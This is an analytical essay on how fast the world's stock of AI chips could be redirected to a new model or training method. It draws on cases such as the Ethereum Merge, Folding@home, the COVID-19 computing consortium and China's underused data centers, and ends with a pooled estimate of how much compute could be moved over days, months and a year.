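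In July 2023, ten months after the Merge, Blockworks reported that this trial was bringing in revenue at a rate of just over $1 million a year. In the year to March 2024, high-performance computing, the part of the business that includes AI, brought in $3.4 million, or 3 percent of revenue, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Achieves Annual Revenue of $114.5 Million, Adjusted EBITDA of $37.5 Million* (2024). By the end of that March, the annual rate had reached $7.2 million. That is about 52 cents a day for each of 38,000 cards, compared with the $2.30 or so a day that an RTX 3080 earned from mining just before the Merge. HIVE was still using some GPUs to mine other coins.

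Weak demand can't fully explain this, because demand for AI computing surged during those 18 months. The cards also needed different hardware around them. A mining machine can use a cheap processor and a slow connection, since the GPUs do nearly all the work and return results only occasionally. Hive's chairman, Frank Holmes, told the Guardian that moving into cloud computing meant buying powerful new servers for the GPUs, along with other upgrades, as quoted in Slashdot's *Companies Once Focused On Mining Cryptocurrency Pivot To Generative AI*. Hive also had to find customers, and the most ambitious ones wanted newer chips.

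Old GPUs can still work well for research on small models, however. *HIVE's Innovation in AI Training Across Borders* (Miller, 2026) reports that researchers at Columbia University spent two months training language models on Hive's A40s in Paraguay, nearly four years after the Merge. But it took Hive at least a year and a half to find AI work for more than a small part of its fleet, even with unusually suitable cards, a single owner and a pilot project already running.

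### Bitcoin miners had only their sites to offer

Bitcoin miners couldn't reuse their chips for AI. Bitcoin's formula needs very little memory, so manufacturers have built chips that compute it extremely fast and can do nothing else. No software can make these chips run a language model. A Bitcoin mining company that moves into AI has to remove them and install GPUs, or let a tenant install its own.

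The miner does keep the site and its electricity supply, which can take years to arrange. Hive is converting a 32-megawatt Bitcoin site in Boden, Sweden. According to Value the Markets' *HIVE Digital Technologies Transforms Bitcoin Mining into AI Powerhouse in Sweden*, Hive planned to finish the design by late October 2025 and start construction before the end of that year. It expected the first revenue about nine months after construction began, compared with up to three years for a typical new data center. At Colossus 1's rate of about 1.4 kilowatts of site power per GPU, 32 megawatts would support about 23,000 GPUs.

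Nine months was Hive's own target, and companies that promise investors a quick conversion may be optimistic. Replacing one kind of mining machine with another was faster. After the Merge, Bitcoin miners quickly took over some of the space and power that Ethereum miners no longer needed. De Vries cites reports that 250,000 to 500,000 new Bitcoin machines had been sitting unused for lack of rack space. DSHR's Blog notes that Bitcoin's guessing rate began to climb about 12 days after the Merge and rose by around 20 percent. Cooler weather also helped, since miners had fewer power cuts. Vera attributed only about 4 percent of Bitcoin's computing power to the space that Ethereum miners had freed.

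A Bitcoin machine needs power, moving air and a basic internet connection. AI servers usually need much better cooling and networking, and customers expect backup power, so the building has to change too. Converting a site adds nothing to the compute stock until somebody supplies the GPUs. After a software advance, converted Bitcoin sites could help new chips start work sooner, but they couldn't add to the existing compute that is redirected first.

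### Volunteers' computers in 2020

Unlike the Merge, the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly gave people a new use for computing that seemed more important than the old ones, and in one case the software was ready. Folding@home, a project founded in 2000, lets volunteers run simulations of how proteins move. In early 2020, it began simulating the new coronavirus's proteins to find places where a drug might attach.

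CoreWeave, then the largest Ethereum miner in the US, switched 6,000 GPUs to Folding@home's coronavirus research in March 2020. Its co-founder Brian Venturo said the company had a test system running within minutes, according to CoinDesk's *Thousands of These Computers Were Mining Cryptocurrency* (2020). The GPUs soon provided more than half of the research's computing power. The switch required no new servers or networking, but CoreWeave gave up about $3,600 a day in mining income, or 60 cents per GPU.

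The public then joined in through Folding@home, which had about 30,000 active devices at the start of 2020. More than 400,000 new ones joined within two weeks of its first announcement of coronavirus simulations, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, report that the total passed a million in less than three months. At the peak, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores were running simulations at the same time. The researchers estimated their combined speed at 1.01 × 10^18 operations a second, five times that of the fastest supercomputer at the time. This estimate was cautious because they assumed every device was slower than a card from before 2015.

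About 15,000 H100s would now match that speed, since each can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second at the precision used for this kind of simulation. Even so, hundreds of thousands of strangers assembled what was then the world's most powerful computing system in a few weeks, without contracts or payment.

They could do so because the project's researchers had spent 20 years learning how to split up its work. A protein may take a long time to change shape, and simulating this as one long sequence could take a computer thousands of years. Folding@home instead runs many short simulations from different starting positions. A volunteer's computer downloads one, runs it independently for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. The researchers combine the results into a map of the shapes the protein can take and the likelihood of moving between them. They use the map to choose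 the most promising starting positions for the next batch.

If a volunteer turns off a computer, the project loses at most one small piece of work, which another machine can redo. Training a large AI model in the usual way is much more easily disrupted, because the chips must exchange results after every step. If each computer had to send a terabyte of updates through a home connection at 20 megabits a second, one exchange would take more than four and a half days. Some AI work, such as running a small model on millions of separate documents, resembles Folding@home, but only if the model fits on each volunteer's machine.

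The project soon had more computers than it could use. IPS News reports that it ran out of simulations to hand out, and that returning results overloaded its servers. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others helped it expand its servers. xAI had a similar problem early on, when it was short of reinforcement learning tasks.

### Supercomputers for COVID-19 researchers

Governments, universities and technology companies opened their supercomputers to Covid-19 researchers almost as quickly. *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) gives the timeline. IBM and others began discussing the idea on March 11 and 12, 2020, and IBM took it to the White House on March 17. President Trump announced the consortium on March 22, and the first researchers applied on March 24. The first project started on March 26, about two weeks after the discussions began and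 nine days after IBM approached the White House.

The members initially offered systems with a combined speed of more than 300 petaflops (3 × 10^17 operations a second). Within several months, the consortium had 43 members, whose systems had more than 50,000 GPUs and a combined speed of over 600 petaflops. It had received 50 proposals by April 15 and 100 by May 9.

The organizers saved time by skipping formal legal agreements. Members, including rivals such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, accepted a short statement that they would provide computing for free, at their own risk and without liability to one another. The National Science Foundation already had an online system that handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year, and the consortium adapted it in a few days. Scientists reviewed each proposal, and a second group matched it to a suitable machine. The researchers then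 had to sign up with the organization that ran the machine. The organizers expected this to be slow, but it usually took a day or two because staff gave the requests priority.

The computers needed little preparation. Supercomputer centers constantly switch between the jobs of different research groups, so a COVID-19 project could join the usual queue and move ahead of less urgent work. The projects were also independent of one another, so one could run at a national laboratory and another on Microsoft's cloud.

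Researchers could apply for the 600 petaflops, but they may have used far less. The consortium lacked good data on use because it had no time to connect its members to a common accounting system. Members gave away time on machines that governments had often already paid for, and refusing during an emergency would have looked bad. AI companies might be much less willing to hand their best clusters to a competitor with a new algorithm.

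The consortium supported only work that researchers could publish, because it had no agreements to protect trade secrets. Brase and colleagues think this probably made the consortium less useful to companies developing treatments. They also found that projects closest to patient care were less successful than basic research on the virus. The teams on those patient-care projects often had little experience with supercomputers and trouble getting patient data, and faster access to the machines couldn't make up for either problem.

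## Which chips suit which software advances?

Almost any recent AI chip can run new weights for a familiar kind of model, so most existing compute could be used for a software advance that consists of new weights. Much less could be used for a new training method, because ordinary training needs thousands of similar chips on one fast network. The chips' combined peak speed doesn't reflect this difference.

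### What each job needs from the hardware

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the user's whole request at once, which mostly requires fast arithmetic. In decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. For every token, they read the model's weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Decoding speed therefore depends mainly on memory speed, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) explains.

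An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second and can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Producing a token takes two operations per weight. If each weight takes up one byte and the chip serves a single user, it does only two operations for every byte it reads, so it runs at less than 1 percent of its peak speed. Serving 150 users at once could in theory bring it up to its peak, because it could read each weight once and use it for all of them. But each user's KV cache also takes up memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts that model's cache at about 70 kilobytes per token of conversation. At that rate, 150 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would fill about a terabyte, more than the weights take up.

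The interconnect can also limit inference. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to nine small subnetworks, called experts, which may be on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that with 400-gigabit network links, this communication alone would limit the model to about 67 tokens a second per user. With the links inside Nvidia's GB200 systems, which are 18 times as fast, the limit would be about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical, and real systems are slower.

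Training depends far more on the interconnect than inference does, and it also takes more memory. The 14-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example would fill the memory of 175 H100s, leaving none for the computation itself.

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training, which can run on different chips. The chips that generate attempts can be older or in another building, as long as they receive new weights often enough. If the updates come too slowly, the model learns from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

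### The efficiency factor

An estimate of redirected compute has to correct for these differences. The efficiency factor, *e*, is the speed of the redirected chips at a new job, divided by the speed of a well-run H100 cluster that was built for that job and has the same number of H100-equivalents. If assorted chips totaling 1,000 H100-equivalents produce 300,000 tokens a second, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s would produce 500,000, then *e* is 0.6 and the assorted chips count as 600 H100-equivalents. In the earlier notation, the number of copies becomes *eR*/*c*.

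The nearest thing to a published value comes from Zhang Jin, a manager at the Chinese company Tencent's cloud business. 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article warning of a computing bubble in China, quotes Zhang's estimate that the country's AI data centers deliver 30 percent of their nominal speed. Zhang got this by multiplying 0.6, for how fast the GPUs run, by 0.5, for how fully they are loaded. Only the 0.6 resembles the efficiency factor, because the 0.5 reflects a lack of work, and redirection would supply that work. It's also unclear what speed the 0.6 is measured against, since even a good training job reaches only about 40 percent of peak speed.

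Some chips are more useful for decoding than their peak speed suggests. The table uses the manufacturers' specifications. Its last column divides each chip's memory speed by its peak speed, scaled so that the H100 equals 1. This ratio is a rough value of *e* when memory speed is the only limit.

| Chip | Peak speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Memory speed relative to peak |
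|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.3 | 80 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2.5 | 186 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.46 | 95 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 96 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export rules that limited arithmetic speed, is the extreme case. It counts as about a seventh of an H100 but reads memory faster. A fleet of H20s could therefore run far more copies of a new model than you would expect from its total in H100-equivalents, although it would be slow at training.

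### Old chips, Google's and Amazon's chips, and specialists

Older GPUs provide a small share of total computing power because the total has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2024, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provided 77 percent of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips, and the A100's generation provided 21 percent. The total had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If it kept growing at that rate, all the Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2024 would provide about 19 percent of the total at the end of 2026, and the A100's generation about 4 percent.

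Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are also general enough for both training and inference. Google uses TPUs for its Gemini models, and Anthropic runs Claude on both companies' chips.

But chips became more specialized in 2026. In April, Google announced its first separate TPUs for training (the 8t) and inference (the 8i). According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, both "can run various workloads" but are more efficient at their own. Up to 9,600 of the training chips can share memory as one system, while the inference chip has faster memory and three times as much on-chip storage as its predecessor. Google hasn't published how much slower a training run would be on the 8i.

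Cerebras makes a much more specialized chip, the size of a whole silicon wafer. It has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, which it reads about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own. This makes decoding extremely fast for models that fit. Holding a trillion weights at one byte each would take 23 of these very expensive chips, compared with 13 H100s. Stratechery considers Cerebras chips a poor choice for training because the links between them are weak. It also expects AI agents to run increasingly on slower chips with plenty of cheap memory when nobody is waiting for them. If that happens, a growing share of the stock of chips will be well suited to running new weights but nearly useless for a new training method.

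Specialized chips are also designed around the models that exist at the time. Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the KV caches of today's reasoning models and designed its network around the way those models exchange data. Since new chips take years to develop, a model that worked very differently could arrive long before chips designed for it.

### Moving a model to another family of chips

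Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei each have their own low-level software. To move a model from one company's chips to another's, engineers first get it running. They then rewrite the routines that take the most time, divide the weights differently to suit the new chips' memory and links, and check that small rounding differences don't make the answers worse. Shared programs such as PyTorch and vLLM, which run on recent TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, handle much of the initial setup, but the tuning usually takes longer.

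Developers rarely publish how long it took to move a model to different chips. Huawei offered DeepSeek-R1 on its own chips 12 days after the model's release, but its engineers could have started work up to five weeks before that launch using V3, which had the same design. Huawei also knew the chips because it made them, and it offered only inference. It isn't clear how efficiently the model ran.

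Training is harder to move to a new chip family than inference because small numerical errors can build up over weeks, and thousands of chips have to communicate reliably throughout. A reasonable guess is that a developer new to a chip family would need a few weeks to move inference and several months to move a large training run, though AI coding agents may be shortening both. Anthropic already uses Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, so if it developed better weights for a model of the same design, it could run them on all three almost immediately.

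### Why the slowest chip sets the pace

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips and gives each an equal share of the work. A step takes 10 seconds on 900 of them and 12.5 seconds on the other 100, which are older. No chip can start the next step until all have finished, so every step takes 12.5 seconds and the cluster runs at 80 percent of the speed of 1,000 fast chips. Using only the 900 fast chips would raise that to 90 percent. If the company instead gave each old chip a fifth less work than each fast one, it could use all 1,000 and reach 98 percent.

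Engineers can balance the work this way when they know each chip's speed in advance. They can't plan for a chip that suddenly slows down or fails, and in a large cluster this happens constantly. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure about every 26 seconds.

The mix of chip generations at Colossus 1 caused this kind of trouble for SpaceX. A company that gathered chips quickly after a software advance would probably end up with a mix too.

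### Training across distant sites

A newer method lets groups of chips train one model without waiting for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's version. Each group has its own fast network and a full copy of the model, and it trains on its own share of the data. The software divides the model into 24 fragments and, at each step, sends one fragment from every available group to a central program, so the groups exchange the whole model once every 24 steps. The groups keep training while the central program combines their versions of the fragment, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the result.

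One experiment used eight groups of chips, half of them TPU v6e and half TPU v5p. The slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest, before random variation was added. When the central program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it waited for only one, the chips were always busy, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for the other groups brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

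Extra chips can also join partway through a run. The researchers started training a small model on four groups of chips and added up to twelve more groups for half of the computation. With all twelve added, the run took 0.62 times as long, close to the 0.625 expected from using four times as many chips for half of the work (0.5 + 0.5/4). Conventional training with the same extra chips took 0.80 times as long. With only twice as many chips, conventional training wasn't any faster, because the extra chips had to receive a copy of the model and then exchange results over slow links. So a company could start training a new model on the chips it had free and add others as their old jobs ended.

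Small models can be trained across data centers that are far apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights in four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second and conventional training needed 198. The models' average benchmark scores were nearly the same, at 64.1 and 64.4 percent.

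No one has published a test of this method near the size of the largest training runs. One of the biggest tests, with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the figure assumed earlier for pretraining Grok 4. The results for more than a million chips come from simulated failures, and the team used only thousands of real chips. Bandwidth, at least, shouldn't stop a larger run. A trillion weights at two bytes each are two terabytes. Sending them once every 24 steps, at 10 seconds a step, takes about 67 gigabits a second, a sixth of the capacity of one 400-gigabit link.

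Each group still has to be a large cluster. The researchers used at most 16 groups, so a run on 200,000 GPUs would need about 12,500 in each, connected by a fast network within the group. Few companies have several clusters that size. The method would be of little use to someone with thousands of separate eight-GPU machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* examines training on thousands of scattered computers, which is still far behind the training of the largest models.

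### China's underused data centers

China has had many idle AI chips and a shortage of AI computing at the same time. Local governments and companies announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 of them by the end of 2024. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* cites an MIT Technology Review report that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was idle. Developing Telecoms cites 2025 Reuters figures that put utilization as low as 20 to 30 percent.

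These percentages can measure very different things. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), which rejects the idea of a simple surplus, lists five measures of utilization, from the share of racks that hold equipment to the share of capacity that earns money. An empty rack has no chips to redirect. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that high vacancy in China's data centers coexisted with a shortage of AI capacity. Figures based on chips are the most useful. According to 虎嗅网, a Chinese government institute found that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours that AI data centers offered in 2025. The unused chip-hours are equivalent to about 270,000 chips running for a year.

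In October 2024, The Star's *Tech war* blamed the problem partly on mismatched GPUs and partly on weak demand. Some sites had Nvidia chips and others had Huawei's. A shared cloud would have to combine the two companies' incompatible software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. Most Chinese-made chips can run models, but companies find it hard to use them as efficiently as Nvidia's, according to a summary of the 观察者网 analysis on 虎嗅网. The analysis also argues that 1,000 poorly connected chips may get less done than 200 in a well-tuned cluster.

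Location was another problem. The government encouraged construction in western China, where electricity is cheap, but most customers are in the east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that western sites lacked fiber-optic cables and skilled workers, and argues that they were too far away for inference, which needs quick responses. For language models, distance seems to matter little, because light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through fiber and back, roughly the time a model takes to produce a token or two. The missing cables and staff probably mattered more.

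The commercial causes may have been the most important. Officials subsidized investment, so developers built data centers before finding customers. Many developers planned for companies that would train large models from scratch, but most companies wanted to use or adapt existing models, which required small amounts of inference computing close to their own systems.

In July 2025, Chinese officials were planning a national cloud service to sell surplus computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025). A year later, about 70 percent of the country's AI computing was connected to a national network, but Zhang still put average GPU utilization below 30 percent. Meanwhile, leading AI companies were badly short of chips. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that they were restricting access to their services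 and raising prices.

China still has underused lower-tier computing capacity alongside a shortage of advanced capacity. In July, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributed the underuse to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that China's total AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, up 146 percent in a year. That is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents if officials count operations at the precision common in training. In November, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said that surplus and shortage still existed at the same time. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports Zheng's proposal to rate data centers by the number of days from signing a contract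 to running the first job reliably. Publishing those figures would make it much easier to estimate how quickly compute can be redirected.

This is better evidence about today's stock than the fate of Ethereum miners' cards, because the builders intended these data centers for AI and nearby AI companies badly needed computing power. Much of the capacity still sat unused for two years. But a large software advance would change which chips are worth using. Suppose a badly matched chip has an efficiency factor of 0.3, and its output doesn't cover the cost of electricity and engineers. If each unit of output became worth ten times as much, the same chip would earn three times what a perfectly matched one earned before. Owners would then have a strong reason to find the engineers and use the chip despite its inefficiency.

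### Matching chips to advances

The table gives rough efficiency factors for each kind of software advance. No one has measured these factors directly, so they are judgments based on the evidence above. They assume that engineers have finished any necessary porting.

| Software advance | Chips | Rough efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for a familiar design | Chips that already run similar models | 0.8 to 1 |
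| New weights for a familiar design | Other recent AI chips with enough memory | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| More efficient inference | Chips that suit the new code | 0.7 to 1 |
| More efficient inference | Other chips that can run it | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| New training method | One large cluster of similar chips | 0.8 to 1 |
| New training method | A few large clusters at different sites | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| New training method | Small, scattered clusters | Below 0.1 |

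New model weights could run on the widest range of chips. The main exception is a model much larger than its predecessors, which would be awkward to run on chips with little memory, such as the TPU v6e or Cerebras's wafers.

The best chips for a more efficient inference method depend on what the method saves. If it stores weights in fewer bits, even an old GPU that can't do arithmetic in the new format decodes faster, because it reads less from memory. If the method skips arithmetic, it helps most with prefill and on chips like the H20, whose arithmetic is slow. Engineers would probably write the code for Nvidia's current GPUs first, because those make up so much of the stock.

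A new training method would need one of the few very large clusters, or several big ones and software like Google's. Scattered chips could still help by taking over inference from chips in better-connected clusters, which would free those chips for training. If the method relied on reinforcement learning, scattered chips could also generate attempts for a central cluster to learn from.

These factors apply only if the new software still consists mostly of the large matrix multiplications that today's chips do well. A brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects might depend on many small, irregular steps. If so, its efficiency factor could be low on every chip in the stock, and engineers would need time to find out which chips ran it best.

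## How much compute could be redirected, and how soon?

A large AI company that finished a much better model in December 2026 could probably run it on about 2 million H100-equivalents within a week, 3 to 4 million within a month, and close to 10 million, about a quarter of the world's compute stock, within a year. These are middle values from a rough calculation whose low and high values are far apart. There is decent evidence for the size of the stock, but how much of it people would give up for the new model is mostly a guess, and that guess matters more over longer periods.

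### How large is the stock?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of AI chips in the world from sales, since nobody counts them directly. For Nvidia, it divides each quarter's revenue among the chips the company was selling, then uses their prices to calculate how many of each were sold. It multiplies each number by the chip's peak speed relative to an H100. A million of Google's TPU v7s, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

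Most of the resulting ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The total is a little too low because it leaves out smaller chip designers, but it also includes chips that owners have since retired. Those retired chips inflate the total only a little, because sales have grown so fast that chips from the last two years make up most of it.

The total also includes chips that nobody has installed yet. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working at the end of the year, because those were the ones sold by the end of September. If it takes six months, only 12 million were working.

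*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Google's TPUs added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 38 million by early December 2026. If it had tripled yearly, as it did in 2025, it would be 44 million. The calculation below uses 40 million, with a low value of 29 million and a high value of 50 million.

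### Who uses it?

The five developers with the most compute probably use less than half of the stock between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
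| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is among the firmer ones because the company disclosed how much electric power its data centers had, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, and a GB200 draws about 1.8 kilowatts but is 2.5 times as fast. Other computing equipment adds roughly 14 percent. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles what Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. They also made a separate estimate from typical rental prices and OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025. That gave 1.64 million, which is close to the estimate based on power.

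The figure for Google DeepMind is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, that 69 percent of them were running, and that 46 percent of those were used for DeepMind's work. The 46 percent figure combines several guesses about how Google divides its chips and could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

The five middle estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the stock if 16 million were working and 51 percent if only 12 million were, so the share is likely but not certain to be less than half. The rest of the stock runs smaller developers' models, models with published weights, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific software.

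### What can a developer reassign?

A developer doesn't control all the compute that runs its models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own clouds and decide which machines run them. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft used for OpenAI's models could have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, but OpenAI couldn't have ordered Microsoft to use them for a training run. For Anthropic, the clouds' share was probably about 10 percent of the total, and it counts toward Anthropic's figure because Anthropic pays for that compute.

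How much this matters depends on the software advance. If the developer has better weights, the cloud company can load them on the same machines and will probably want to, because its customers will ask for them. But the developer can't use those machines to train models with a new method.

At Google and Meta, other parts of the business compete for the chips. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents some of it to outsiders such as Anthropic. Analysts think roughly half of Meta's AI compute goes to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta's leaders could reassign those chips immediately, but they would take a large loss because the systems support more than $200 billion a year in advertising sales.

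A developer divides the compute it does control between research and inference. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, and the split was roughly even in 2025. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which have fewer customers, research accounted for 78 and 95 percent of this spending, respectively.

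The half of compute used for inference is easier to move to new weights, because customers have little reason to object to a better model, while researchers lose work if their experiments are stopped. Some compute already shifts between the two halves. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source, that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak use.

Very little of a developer's compute is completely idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes made-up figures to illustrate the format of a report that companies would publish on their chip use, with 64 percent of compute going to research to improve the company's models, 19 percent to serving customers and 7 percent idle. The idle part consists of spare machines, machines under repair and new racks that haven't started work, so even idle chips often have a purpose.

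### The calculation

To estimate how much compute could be redirected, divide the world's chips into pools and ask four things about each. *P* is the size of the pool in H100-equivalents. *s* is the share that its users would release for the new job within a year. *e* is the efficiency factor, which corrects for chips that suit the job badly. *f*(*t*) is the fraction of the released share that has moved by time *t*. The usable redirected compute, *U*, is the sum over all pools:

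*U*(*t*) = Σ *P* × *s* × *e* × *f*(*t*)

Suppose a developer controls 5 million H100-equivalents and would release 70 percent of them. If the efficiency factor is 0.9 and 80 percent of the released compute has been moved after a month, this pool contributes 5 million × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

We assume a leading developer has new weights for a familiar kind of model and keeps them private. It can run the model on its own chips, rent more chips, or sell access through other companies' clouds. We measure time from the day the developer has tested the weights and decides to use them widely, and we count only chips already working on that day.

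The next table gives low, middle and high values for the first three inputs, with pool sizes in millions of H100-equivalents. "E" marks values based mainly on published figures or a past case, and "J" marks values based mainly on judgment.

| Pool | Size | Share released | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chips, including rented ones | 3 / 5 / 7 (E) | 0.4 / 0.7 / 0.9 (J) | 0.8 / 0.9 / 1 (J) |
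| Spare capacity for rent | 0.3 / 1 / 2 (J) | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 (J) | 0.4 / 0.7 / 0.9 (J) |
| Capacity that others own or have under contract | 26 / 34 / 41 (E) | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 (J) | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 (J) |
| Chips outside AI data centers | 3 / 6 / 12 (J) | 0.003 / 0.01 / 0.05 (E) | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.3 (J) |

The fraction moved depends on the time. By definition it reaches 1 after a year.

| Pool | 12 hours | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months |
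|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chips | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.5 (E) | 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 (J) | 0.4 / 0.8 / 1 (E) | 0.8 / 0.95 / 1 (J) |
| Spare capacity for rent | 0 / 0 / 0.1 (J) | 0.05 / 0.3 / 0.7 (J) | 0.3 / 0.7 / 1 (J) | 0.7 / 0.9 / 1 (J) |
| Others' capacity | 0 / 0 / 0 (J) | 0 / 0.02 / 0.1 (E) | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.4 (E) | 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.8 (E) |
| Chips outside AI data centers | 0 / 0 / 0 (J) | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 (E) | 0.5 / 0.8 / 1 (E) | 1 / 1 / 1 (E) |

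### Where the values come from

**The developer's own chips.** OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You 2026). If each company's computing capacity grew in proportion to its spending, OpenAI would have about 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and Anthropic about 4.8 million. The high value of 7 million allows for newer chips that provide more computing per dollar.

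The middle value of 0.7 is all of the half used for inference plus two-fifths of the half used for research. A cautious company might redirect only 0.4 of its compute, because some business customers depend on the exact behavior of an older model and its researchers are working on the model after this one. The high value excludes little besides spare machines and the compute that runs the small models that check for misuse.

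Half a day is enough for the mechanical steps, but a company would probably watch the new model handle real traffic on some of its machines before switching the rest. The middle value for 12 hours means moving 350,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's nightly switch and Alibaba's scheduler involve similar or larger fractions of a fleet, but far fewer chips. The value for a month reflects the closing of the Sora app, which OpenAI completed 33 days after announcing it.

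**Spare capacity for rent.** This pool is probably small. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold. Rental prices had by then risen about 30 percent during the year, but in late November they were falling again and some startups were trying to sublet chips, so there is clearly some slack. If a million H100-equivalents were available, or 2.5 percent of the stock, the developer would get perhaps half of them, since rivals would also bid and some sellers would withdraw their offers.

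**Others' capacity.** This pool holds most of the world's chips, and its users include the developer's rivals. A good part of it is abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10 percent of the computing capacity shipped since 2022 went to China, which would be 4 million H100-equivalents of the current stock. An American developer that keeps its weights secret could hardly use that capacity.

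A middle share of 0.3 means that within a year, users of about 30% of this capacity decide the new model is worth more than what they now run. Some would rent their chips to the developer. Others would buy access through a cloud company, which would then move its own machines to the new model. There is no past case to base this share on, and it depends heavily on how good the model is.

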